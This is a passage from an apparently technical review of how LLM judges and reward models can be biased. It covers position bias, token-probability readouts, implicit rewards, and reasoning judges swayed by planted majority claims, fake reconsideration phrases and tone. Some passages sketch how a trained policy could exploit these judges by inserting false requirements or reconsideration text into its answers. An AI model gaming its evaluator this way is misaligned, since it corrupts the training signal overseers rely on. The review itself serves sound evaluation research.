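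The interface returned only the five most likely tokens at each position. A program that read the first position would find one rating among them, a 3, and record it with certainty even though its probability was only 0.06%. The paper's procedure avoids this by scanning the reply for the first rating and reading the alternatives at that position, though the model then has to generate a few tokens.

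*Cherry-pick Override* describes a similar failure. Its judge had to answer with one of four letters, and the letter was not always the first token. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and fragments of further text. Each of the other three letters had a probability below one in ten billion, and probabilities that small are of little use for measuring how close the decision was.

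A score alone doesn't show whether it came from the wrong source. *Auditing the Judge* recomputed p(Yes) for every record and found an outdated file of stored probabilities that all the automatic version checks had missed.

### The same pairs, read in two ways

Villuri and colleagues measured how reading the verdict from token probabilities affects position bias. They tested five open models: Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B and 8B), Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The judges compared pairs of answers from JudgeBench (620 pairs, mostly technical questions) and LLMBar (419 short instruction-following tasks). They saw each pair in both orders, with a prompt that ended by asking for exactly one character.

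The researchers read each verdict in two ways. The forced read takes whichever of the two verdict tokens is more probable at the first position, even if the judge would have written something else. The generated read lets the judge write up to 500 tokens, then searches for a phrase such as "the answer is X". If it finds none, the judge gets a second attempt with 1,500 tokens.

A pair counts as compliant if the judge's most likely first token was a verdict in both answer orders. Three Qwen3 judges failed to comply on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs, depending on the model and the labels. Of the 924 non-compliant cases across these conditions, the forced read flipped on 829 (89.7%) when the answers changed places, while the generated read flipped on 439 (47.5%).

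In each of the 829 flips, the forced read picked the same slot in both orders, the first slot in 827 of them.

A fixed logit bonus for the first answer would explain this. If the judge is about to write "Let me compare the two answers", it may not have computed any difference in quality yet, so the bonus would determine the verdict. The first answer is labeled X in both orders, so the experiment can't separate a bonus for the first position from a bonus for the label X.

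The judge is highly sensitive to order even when it generates its verdict, flipping on 47.5% of pairs. Reading the verdict without generation nearly doubles that figure, and this method overstated the flip rate in all five conditions. A position-bias figure obtained without generation is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

### Two characters can change the result

The table below gives eight of the ten conditions. Its last column uses a selective read, which takes the first token where the pair is compliant and generates text for the orders where the judge didn't begin with a verdict. The two flip rates can differ only on non-compliant pairs, so their equality in the first two rows is not a finding.

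| Judge | Test | Labels | Compliant pairs | Flips, forced read | Flips, selective read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 100% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 97.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
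| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

Changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised Qwen3-8B's compliance from 50.6% to 67.6%, and changing the test instead raised it to 100%. Model size does not reliably predict compliance, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 complied more often than both the smaller and the larger model. Villuri and colleagues also cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B, given a multiple-choice prompt, began with a valid answer only 9.5% of the time. Compliance therefore has to be measured separately for each combination of model, prompt and task.

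A judge that complies more often can also be more biased. Qwen3-8B complied more often with the labels 1 and 2 than with X and Y, but it also flipped more often under both reads. The published rates imply that at least 86% of its compliant pairs flipped with the labels 1 and 2. For this judge, the choice of labels changed the selective flip rate by 27 points, more than the 22-point gap between the two reads in the worst condition. An auditor who generates every verdict would still need to test several sets of labels.

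*TOPReward* shows the same sensitivity. Its developers chose "True" because it separated successful attempts from failures most clearly. They also found that chat templates, the standard markers that wrap a user's message, could substantially reduce performance, so they omit the template where the model's interface allows it.

### Why accuracy hides the problem

Accuracy barely changed in most conditions despite an error of this size. The two reads differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten conditions, and by 6.7 points at most.

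A judge that always picks the first slot is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly 50% over both orders. The generated read was also close to chance on these pairs, because the judges couldn't tell which answer was better even after writing. The forced read changed how the judges guessed, which raised the flip rate by 42 points but left accuracy the same.

Reading the verdict without generation mostly misleads people who audit a judge for position bias. People who only need rankings lose little, at least on questions the judge can't answer anyway. Skipping generation might do more harm with a stronger judge, which could have solved the problem by writing out its reasoning first.

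Averaging the probabilities over both answer orders, as Wang and colleagues' GRAM judge does, further limits the damage from position bias. If the judge gives the first slot a probability of 0.9 in both orders, each answer averages 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference. In training, a verdict locked to position would give the policy no useful signal, but it wouldn't push the policy in a wrong direction either.

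### Generating only when it is needed

The selective read is also a practical fix, since it had to generate text for only 1,678 of 11,596 prompts across all ten conditions, 85.5% fewer than generating every time. The reduction was 58.9% in the least compliant condition and 100% where the judge always led with a verdict.

Reading the verdict from first-token probabilities isn't an exact substitute for generation, because a judge can open with one letter and then choose the other after reasoning. For each of four judges, Villuri and colleagues checked 300 compliant pairs, meaning pairs on which the judge opened with a verdict. Among those with a readable final verdict, Qwen3-4B contradicted its first token in 5.5% of cases, Phi-3.5-mini in 5.4%, Qwen3-8B in 2.8% and Llama-3.1-8B in none. High compliance alone therefore doesn't show that a judge's first token is reliable. Phi-3.5-mini opened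 with a verdict on 97.1% of pairs but still contradicted its first token more often than Qwen3-8B did.

Another possible remedy is to write the beginning of the judge's reply, for example "The better answer is", so that the next token is likely to be a verdict. Villuri and colleagues did not test this. It would address the problem of first tokens that aren't verdicts, but it would not let the judge work through a hard question before answering.

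The evidence is narrow. Llama and Phi produced only 19 non-compliant pairs between them, so the comparison of 89.7% with 47.5% rests on Qwen3 alone. The 924 cases also include repeated uses of the same 620 JudgeBench pairs. All five judges have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. They could not test the leading commercial models, which don't expose the necessary logits.

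The gap also depends on the prompt's request for a single character. A prompt that invited reasoning would probably lower compliance and widen the gap, while a carefully designed one-token prompt might close it. Villuri and colleagues found no published position-bias figure that came from a forced read, so their result is a warning about common tools and doesn't overturn any particular measurement.

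### Favourite numbers

A judge that does open with a rating can still be biased toward certain digits. When answers are scored separately with only two verdict words, a fixed bias toward one word adds the same amount to every logit gap, so it can change how many answers score above a cut-off but not their ranking.

With several possible ratings, a fixed preference for one digit can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge divides its probability equally between 3 and 5 for one answer, which gives an expected score of 4.0. For another answer, it puts 95% on 4 and 5% on 3, which gives 3.95. If a preference for the digit 3 doubles that digit's weight, the scores after renormalising are 3.67 and 3.90, so the second answer now ranks higher.

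To measure such preferences, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, ask the judge for random numbers. They average its probabilities over ten phrasings of the request and correct the logit of each rating:

corrected logit = logit + λ × ln(uniform probability / probability in the random draw)

Suppose a judge asked to pick one of five ratings at random picks 3 in 40% of cases, when an even draw would give 20%. The correction with λ = 1 then halves the weight of 3. The researchers choose λ using examples with known human scores. In one version, they put the judging instructions before the request for a random number, because the preferred digits vary with the task.

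When five open models rated the similarity of two sentences, this version raised their average rank correlation with human scores from 0.619 to 0.715. Most of the gain came from Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.075 to 0.470, while the other four gained between 0.002 and 0.060. When the same models rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the average rose only from 0.130 to 0.138. An older correction, which measures the judge's preferences on an empty input such as "N/A", reached 0.156. On this task, which is the closest to ordinary judging, a preference for certain digits explains little of the disagreement with people.

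### Scoring an answer by the likelihood of its own words

An implicit reward model also works from token probabilities, but it never asks for a verdict. It measures how much more likely the answer itself has become under a model trained on preferences:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the trained model, π_ref is usually the same model before that training, and β is a fixed scale. The formula comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate judge. Any model trained this way can serve as a judge.

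A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm turns the reward into a sum. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, writes it as

score = Σ [ln π(token | text so far) − ln π_ref(token | text so far)]

and notes that the user needs both models to compute it.

The judge can respond to style as well as to the result, because the sum treats all tokens alike. In the correct solution to the cable problem, if training has doubled the probability of "16" where the solution states the price of the bundle, that token adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the score. If training has also doubled the probability of "Therefore" at the start of a sentence, that word adds 0.69 as well.

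Very unlikely tokens can add even more. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million contributes 6.9, ten times as much as "16", although neither model would ever write it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used the difference between two models' log probabilities to find the words that each favoured, which could give junk tokens very large values. To correct this, the paper multiplies each difference by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the contribution in this example to almost nothing.

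The formula has a separate term for each token, so developers can also use it to reward single steps of a solution. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) explains that this is appealing because the training data need only mark whole answers as right or wrong, which takes less work than marking each step. But training fits only the total for a complete answer, so it doesn't ensure that the partial sums used to reward steps measure the quality of the steps so far.

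### Same data, same loss, another readout

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues come close to a clean comparison of formats, which is rare. They trained scalar heads and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so only the computation of the reward differed.

The first proof covers a simplified case in which every answer is a single word and training leaves the hidden states unchanged. Each word in the vocabulary has its own row of output weights, and when the chosen and rejected words follow the same prompt, a training step changes only those two words' rows. Words that never appeared in training therefore keep their original weights, and their implicit rewards stay equal. The judge's accuracy on pairs of such words stays at 50% however long training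 lasts, even if it ranks every training pair correctly.

A scalar head uses the same weights for all words. If the language model gives "yes" and "certainly" similar hidden states, a head that has learned to reward "yes" will also reward "certainly". The theorem guarantees success only when the hidden states are similar in this way.

In a small experiment, researchers trained two kinds of judge, scalar heads and implicit reward models, on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). Both kinds of judge learned to rank these answers perfectly. On new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope", the scalar heads still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward models were right only about 2% of the time.

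That is far worse than guessing, so these judges had learned something that led them to wrong verdicts. The likely cause is that the probabilities at each position must sum to 1. When training makes "yes" more likely, it makes other words at that position, including "certainly", less likely. When it makes "no" less likely, "nope" can become more likely. This effect cancels in the theorem, because both words compete at the same position, but it doesn't cancel in longer answers with different openings. Razin and colleagues likewise find that raising the reward of one answer can lower that of another with the same meaning.

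### Ordinary preference data

The effect was smaller on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either 2,000 pairs of chat answers from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from RewardMATH. They also trained a token-probability judge that scores each answer by the probability of "Yes", without reasoning first.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Probability of Yes | Implicit reward |
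|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward models did worst when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. After chat training, paraphrasing the test answers with GPT-4.1 reduced their accuracy from 64.6% to 57.9%. The scalar heads also lost accuracy, from 75.2% to 68.7%, but stayed well ahead. Poor paraphrases can't explain much of the drop, because 39 of the 40 that the researchers checked by hand kept the original meaning.

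The third row shows the opposite result, with implicit reward models trained on chat judging maths and code better than either alternative. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Oddly, on the maths questions from RewardBench, the implicit models averaged 73.7% after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on maths. The maths training seems to have taught them the wording of one dataset and made them lose a more general ability they had before.

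The researchers also tested other explanations for the gap. One is that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because raising a correct answer's reward also means making the model more likely to write that answer. They trained judges to recognise a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, which is much easier to check than to find. The implicit judge identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the scalar head, but couldn't produce any valid routes, so judging well doesn't require the model to learn to generate. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the gap remained when the implicit reward dropped the reference model, and when the scalar head used the hidden states of all the answer's tokens instead of only the last.

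These experiments measure accuracy on fixed pairs. They don't show how a policy would exploit an implicit reward, though a policy does control its word choice, which these judges overweight.

### Why reading Yes is different

The judges that gave the probability of Yes behaved much more like scalar heads. They also ranked the reworded agreement answers perfectly, and they matched the scalar heads almost exactly on reworded chat answers. This comparison is slightly less controlled because these judges trained on a different loss, which raises the probability of Yes after chosen answers and of No after rejected ones.

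The arithmetic suggests why the two are alike. A token's logit is its row of output weights multiplied by the hidden state h, so the normalised score of a Yes/No judge is

sigmoid((w_Yes − w_No) · h)

Reading the verdict from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" is equivalent to using a scalar head whose weights are the difference between those two tokens' rows in the vocabulary layer. The judge scores every answer with the same two rows, whatever its wording, so what it learns about one wording can carry over to another. An implicit reward, as in DPO, uses the rows for the answer's own words, which change with every paraphrase. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on maths and word puzzles, a Yes/No judge selected better solutions than a judge trained with DPO, which fits this account.

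## Written verdicts: what reasoning in text can correct and what it can be led by

A judge that writes its verdict can work through a problem before deciding, as the reasoning judge did with the cable problem. This helps only if the verdict depends on the reasoning and the reasoning depends on the answers' content, not on cues around them.

### How developers train a judge to reason

The simplest method is to prompt an existing model to compare two answers and explain its verdict, as in MT-Bench. Developers who train a reasoning judge often work in two stages. First, the judge learns to imitate rationales that a stronger model wrote. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes several rationales for each pair of answers, and the optimiser makes the rationales that end in the right verdict more likely.

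Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way. It first imitated 9,000 rationales from DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, and then went through reinforcement learning on 21,000 pairs. With free-form rationales, its average accuracy on five tests was 73.3% after imitation and 76.9% after reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, removing rationales with incorrect verdicts from the imitation data raised the judge's score only from 69.8% to 70.1%, so imitation may mainly teach the judge how to set out a comparison.

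The reward in the second stage depends only on the verdict, so a judge can be rewarded for a right verdict backed by bad reasons. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of training pairs, and the judge gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A judge that always writes "this answer is more thorough" and picks the longer one scores 0.2 on average. Proper checking scores higher, so training favours it wherever the judge can do it. On pairs that the judge can't check, picking the longer answer still does better than guessing, so training reinforces the argument from length, much as it reinforces a preference for length in a scalar head.

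*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge to compare rationales. The judge sees two rationales for the same pair, one that reached the right verdict and one that reached the wrong verdict, and learns to prefer the first. Training on 13,700 ordinary pairs and 3,400 of these comparisons gave an average accuracy of 80.3% on two tests, against 79.1% for training on 17,100 ordinary pairs. But the label still comes from the verdict, so a rationale that reached the right verdict for a bad reason counts as the better one.

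### What reasoning can correct

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also compared two styles of rationale. A "breadth" judge lists many criteria and applies each to both answers. A "depth" judge first solves the problem, then compares the answers with its solution. On RewardBench's maths questions, the depth judge scored 89.0% after both stages of training, the breadth judge 69.3%, and a judge with ordinary rationales 86.4%. The breadth judge wrote more (824 tokens on average, against 702), but the extra text did not make up for not solving the problem first.

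On preference questions, where there is often no solution to check, both styles averaged 71.0%, against 68.9% for ordinary rationales. A judge that learned both styles did best, with 72.6% on preference and 78.7% on correctness. Reinforcement learning also taught it when to use each style. The share of its rationales written in the style the researchers had paired with the question type rose from 73% to 95%, although style was not part of the reward.

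There is also evidence that reasoning protects against cues. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) added cues to 1,000 RewardBench samples and ran its judges with and without a thinking mode. Verdicts were more stable with thinking for every type of cue, including length, position and a claimed majority. Padding was especially damaging without thinking, when average consistency was about 74%.

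Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two reasoning models with closely related models that answer directly. They matched DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 with the Llama 3.3 model it is based on. In one test they put an irrelevant sentence, such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend", into the correct answer. On the Emerton preference dataset, this lowered accuracy by 12 points for R1 and 30 for V3, and by 4 points for the Llama-based reasoning model and 20 for Llama itself.

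Developers can also tell a written-verdict judge to ignore a particular cue, but the results are mixed. In one test, the prompt falsely claimed that most people preferred the wrong answer. Warning five judges to decide before looking at others' opinions raised their average accuracy from 47% to 66% on one preference dataset. With the same warning, their average accuracy on chemistry questions went from 50% to 48%.

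Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a prompt for ordinary rationales that tells the judge not to let length influence its decision. In one of their examples, a question about which metal reaction is most likely, the ordinary rationale still favored a wrong answer because that answer "goes further by analyzing multiple options". The breadth rationale made the same mistake, but the depth rationale avoided it by first working out the right reaction.

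### Explanations that follow the verdict

A written explanation can sound convincing without having played any part in the decision. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) looked for this by changing the labels on texts while leaving the texts alone. In most of the experiments, one language model wrote two summaries that paraphrased each other, and a judge chose the better one or declared a tie. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences. The researchers hid the labels, showed them, swapped them, or replaced them with uninformative badges. In a fifth condition, they showed the swapped labels first and then corrected them.

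Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged the summaries under three protocols. With the direct prompt, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. The criteria prompt adds accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as standards. In the "locked notes" protocol, the judge writes notes with quotations for each criterion, scores the summaries from those notes alone, and then gives a verdict. In two further tests, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or gave it a more assertive tone.

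| Range across the five judges | Direct | Criteria | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties when labels are hidden | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts changed after label correction | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards the assertive summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations that echo the padding cue | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

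Naming the criteria made the judges more responsive to padding and tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone raises scores on criteria such as fluency, and padding could do the same for completeness. The judges' explanations then describe these features as strengths, for instance by calling redundant text detailed.

However, we can learn little from this result about judges that reason first. The researchers describe the criteria judge as writing notes and scores before its verdict, but the printed template has only two output fields, the verdict and then the explanation. A language model writes in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't influence it. Of the three protocols, only the locked notes clearly put the evidence first, and they were the least affected by cues.

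Some of that advantage comes from the protocol itself. A judge that must score from finished notes has little chance to react when the labels change, and a judge that usually declares a tie has fewer preferences to reverse. Ties can't fully explain the advantage, though, because the criteria judge also declared many ties when labels were hidden and still changed most of its verdicts after the correction.

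Two of the study's other measures are harder to interpret. One is the share of all movement in verdicts that goes in the direction the label favours. With the direct prompt, this share was 100% for the original labels but about zero for the swapped ones. If the judges were following the label, swapping the labels should have moved their preference to the other summary. The same figures could arise if any label, whichever summary it favoured, nudged judges towards the same one.

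The second measure is how much the explanation changes when the verdict stays the same, computed as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2. The reported values of 0.75 to 0.81 would require similarities of −0.50 to −0.62, which is implausible for two explanations of the same comparison. The values under padding are more believable, at 0.14 to 0.18 for the direct prompt and 0.08 to 0.11 for locked notes. The study covers only summaries and small models and gives no confidence intervals.

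### Claims that enter the reasoning

False claims in the prompt can mislead a judge's reasoning even when it comes before the verdict. When Wang, Lou and colleagues told judges that a majority favoured the wrong answer, R1's accuracy on the Emerton dataset fell from 73% to 37%. In its reasoning traces, R1 began with an independent assessment, identified the conflict with the supposed majority, and gradually revised its standards until they supported the majority's choice.

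The paper's figures contradict its conclusion that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this cue. Averaged over four preference datasets, R1 lost 20.5 points, while V3, which doesn't reason before answering, lost 32.5. The Llama-based reasoning model lost 27.8 and Llama lost 36.5. GPT-4o, which also doesn't reason before answering, lost only 7.3, so differences between model families were larger than the effect of reasoning.

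False majorities lowered accuracy much less on exam questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology, by at most 4 points on average. A judge can work out many of these answers for itself. The models were also choosing among ten options, which is closer to taking an exam than to judging another model's work. A false expert endorsement had a larger effect on the same questions. Average accuracy fell by 11 points for R1 and 22 for V3, but by 20 for the Llama-based reasoning model and only 14 for Llama.

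Small differences in this study mean little. V3's accuracy on Emerton without any cue ranged from 54% to 70% across experiments, even though each result is an average of three runs.

A follow-up paper, *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 models with false arguments placed after the two answers. A brief endorsement, such as "Most experts agree B is correct, as it is commonly cited", did the most harm, and longer fake arguments did less. On preference data, reasoning models kept their original verdict in 40% of cases after the brief endorsement and in 60% after a fake passage of self-reflection. On factual questions, reasoning models resisted false arguments better than the other models did. In several traces, the judge repeated the planted phrases almost word for word, as if they were its own analysis.

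These tests planted text outside the answers, where a policy can't write, but a policy can make the same sort of claim within its answer. In the cable problem, answer B might add that a complete solution must also state the yearly saving, and then give it as $504. A judge that adopted this requirement would mark down answer A for omitting the saving, although the question didn't require it.

### An answer that looks reconsidered

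Wang, Lou and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested favoured the second answer. Across the four preference datasets, R1 was right 70% of the time when the better answer came first and 81% when it came second. They suspected that the models had learned to treat earlier text as preliminary thinking and later text as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models' preference for the later answer grew.

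Reasoning can't be the main cause of this bias. V3, which doesn't reason before answering, was 54.5% accurate when the better answer came first and 89% accurate when it came second, a gap three times as large as R1's. The researchers note the resemblance between the two DeepSeek models and suggest that they share training data. GPT-4o leaned slightly towards the first answer.

The follow-up measured the effect of several such phrases, including "Let me think" and "However, on the second thought", always with the wrong answer second. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15% in the worst cases on preference data and typically by 2 to 9% on factual questions. The accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on the preference datasets dropped from 79% to 65%. Models that don't reason first kept about 10% more of their verdicts than reasoning models did.

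This design can't separate a shift towards the second answer from an increase in ordinary mistakes, because both lower accuracy when the second answer is always wrong. The researchers also sampled the verdicts, so reasoning models will look less robust if their verdicts simply vary more between runs. The result still conflicts with the finding in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* that thinking helped against every cue. One likely reason is that these phrases imitate the text that reasoning models produce, while padding does not. Newer models did better whether or not they reasoned, with GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-72B among the most accurate and stable.

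A policy could try to exploit this by opening its answer with text that looks like reconsideration. If the trainer shuffles the order, the trick would help mainly when the answer comes second.

### Confident and hedged answers

Scalar heads scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones, and hedged statements lowest. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, found the same ranking in most of the five written-verdict judges they tested. They added common expressions of certainty or doubt to answers without changing whether the answers were correct. In one task, the judge marked a single answer as correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer. In the other, it chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of presentation.

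| Judge | Accepts correct answer, plain | Accepts correct answer, hedged | Picks correct answer, both plain | Picks correct answer, only it hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

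The first two columns of figures cover answers that GPT-4 wrote. Whether they were correct depended on the reference answer, yet GPT-4o rejected many more of them once they contained a hedge. Some rejections may be reasonable, since a few hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", look like refusals. But human graders were almost unaffected, with 87.3% accuracy on plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

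Hedges also made judges reject more wrong answers. Llama-3-8B's false-positive rate on GPT-4's answers fell from 53% to 13%, so for this judge a hedge has much the same effect as a stricter cut-off. Emphatic language usually also lowered acceptance slightly, so a policy would have much the same incentives as it would with a scalar head.

The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking of models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it won only 22.8%. Changes to the judge's prompt reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

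None of these five judges is a reasoning model. Tapwal and colleagues' test of assertive tone is more recent, but it also used older models without a built-in reasoning stage. With the direct prompt, their judges shifted towards the assertive summary, whereas Lee and colleagues found a mild penalty for emphatic wording. The results are compatible because Tapwal and colleagues rewrote the whole tone of a summary, while Lee and colleagues inserted phrases such as "very confidently" that can sound out of place.

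### Position bias in longer and self-checked rationales

Qin and colleagues tested whether a judge that checks its own rationales is less affected by the order of the answers. In their full method, the judge writes eight rationales for a pair of answers. The method then picks the rationale whose least certain tokens have the highest average log probability and compares the other seven with it. A vote among the rationales that win these comparisons decides the verdict. This takes 15 generations per pair, compared with one for a simple judge.

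Qin and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the better answer in both orders. By that standard, a 4-billion-parameter judge's average over five tests rose from 54.3% to 64.5%, while its ordinary accuracy on four of the tests rose by only 3.7 points. They interpret this as a large reduction in position bias.

The measure mixes position bias with accuracy, because a judge that improves for any reason will be right in both orders more often. A rough calculation can separate them. If ordinary accuracy averages over the two orders, it equals the share of pairs that are right in both orders plus half the share on which the verdict depends on order. That gives

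share decided by order = 2 × (accuracy − share right in both orders)

The last column below applies this formula to the four tests that report both figures. The results are only estimates because the two figures come from different samples.

| Judge | Right in both orders (five tests) | Decided by order (estimate, four tests) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 54.3% | 34% |
| 4B, rewarded for verdicts | 59.7% | 24% |
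| 4B, also trained to compare rationales | 61.7% | 23% |
| 4B, full self-checking method | 64.5% | 19% |
| 8B, untrained | 59.8% | 27% |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 61.0% | 24% |
| 8B, also trained to compare rationales | 62.5% | 24% |
| 8B, full self-checking method | 63.7% | 24% |

On this estimate, most of the reduction in position bias came from ordinary reinforcement learning on verdicts. Self-checking reduced the bias further for the smaller judge. For the larger judge, self-checking raised accuracy, but order still influenced the verdict on nearly a quarter of all pairs, about the same share as without it.

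Part of the remaining gain comes from voting. On two tests, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 80.3% with a single rationale, 80.9% with a vote among a random subset of its rationales, and 81.9% with a vote among those selected by the self-check. These figures measure ordinary accuracy, so they don't show how much voting contributes to consistency between orders.

Asking judges to check themselves for bias did not reduce their position bias. Wang, Lou and colleagues added such an instruction to five judges' prompts. On a preference dataset, average accuracy went from 70% to 69% when the better answer came first and from 74% to 78% when it came second, so the gap between the two positions grew from 4 points to 9.

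There is less evidence on length. R1 has a smaller gap between positions than V3, which suggests that some reasoning can be better than none, but the two models also differ in other ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' work on breadth and depth reports accuracy but does not test whether verdicts stay the same when the order changes. Their breadth judge does show that a longer rationale can be worse, and a list of criteria would not by itself correct a preference for one position.

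## Length, tone, formatting and position compared across formats

Studies of a single format use different cues, test pairs and measures, so they can't show which format resists a given cue best. Two 2026 studies each run the same tests on more than one format. One compares scalar heads with written verdicts. The other compares written verdicts with a newer kind of judge that returns probabilities without writing anything.

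### Scalar heads against written verdicts

The main measure in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that a cue turns wrong. The researchers used human-labelled answer pairs to test 11 written-verdict judges on 12 cues and 7 scalar heads on 9 of them. For seven of the cues, including length, formatting and tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. For two identity cues, the researchers put a prefix such as "I am a woman" on the better answer. The other three cues are a claimed majority, a swapped order, and a phrase between the answers that suggests reconsideration. The researchers did not test the scalar heads on these three because they only make sense when a judge sees both answers in one prompt.

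The two most closely matched judges are Qwen3-8B, prompted to write its verdict, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar head that starts from the same model. Length overturned 41.2% of the written judge's correct verdicts and 12.5% of the scalar head's. An assertive tone overturned 17.7% of the written judge's and 7.0% of the scalar head's, and agreement with the user overturned 26.9% and 10.5%. Formatting affected both about equally, overturning 22.4% and 22.2%.

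The scalar head's lead may have little to do with its format. Skywork's developers trained it on 26 million preference pairs, while Qwen3-8B had only prompted instructions for judging. The scalar head was also more accurate before any cue was added (85.2% against 72.5% on the length pairs), and a cue is less likely to overturn a verdict when the judge detects a clear difference between the answers.

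Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger written judge, had almost the same results as the Skywork head. Length overturned 11.2% of its correct verdicts, an assertive tone 5.9% and formatting 22.1%. Written judges fine-tuned for judging did much worse. Length overturned 73.8% of the correct verdicts from Auto-J (13 billion parameters), and an assertive tone overturned 68.4% of those from Prometheus (7 billion). The weaker scalar heads fell in between. For one built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 31.8% for length, 20.6% for an assertive tone and 38.4% for formatting.

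The published overall rates are hard to compare because they average twelve cues for written judges and nine for scalar heads. If we keep only the nine shared cues and weight each by its number of test pairs as Zhou and colleagues do, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate falls from 10.2% to 8.5%. The large open model Kimi-K2 drops from 12.4% to 9.1%, which moves it ahead of the two best scalar heads (both 11.4%). The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini follow at 12.0% and 14.1%, and Qwen3-8B at 20.8%. The other five scalar heads range from 20.6% to 26.6%. All four fine-tuned written judges are worse than every scalar head, from 27.6% for Selene to 51.8% for Prometheus.

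Selene is a useful comparison because it is built on Llama 3.1 8B, like most of the scalar heads in the test. Developers trained both to judge, and here the scalar heads score higher. The benchmark doesn't support a general ranking of the two formats, because the best written judges are much larger general-purpose models and the best scalar heads have unusually good training data.

The way the researchers filtered the test pairs may also favour strong written judges. After adding a cue, either by rewriting or as an identity prefix, they kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the answer that people had preferred. The filter is meant to remove pairs where rewriting changed which answer was better, and in a human check of 100 surviving rewritten pairs, the original preference still held in 97. But the filter also removed 173 of 500 pairs with gender cues and 203 of 500 with race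 cues, although these cues add only a short prefix, which can hardly change an answer's quality. Gemini's choice on the removed pairs either differed from the human label even without the prefix or changed because of it. The test is therefore less likely to include pairs on which a cue misleads a strong written judge.

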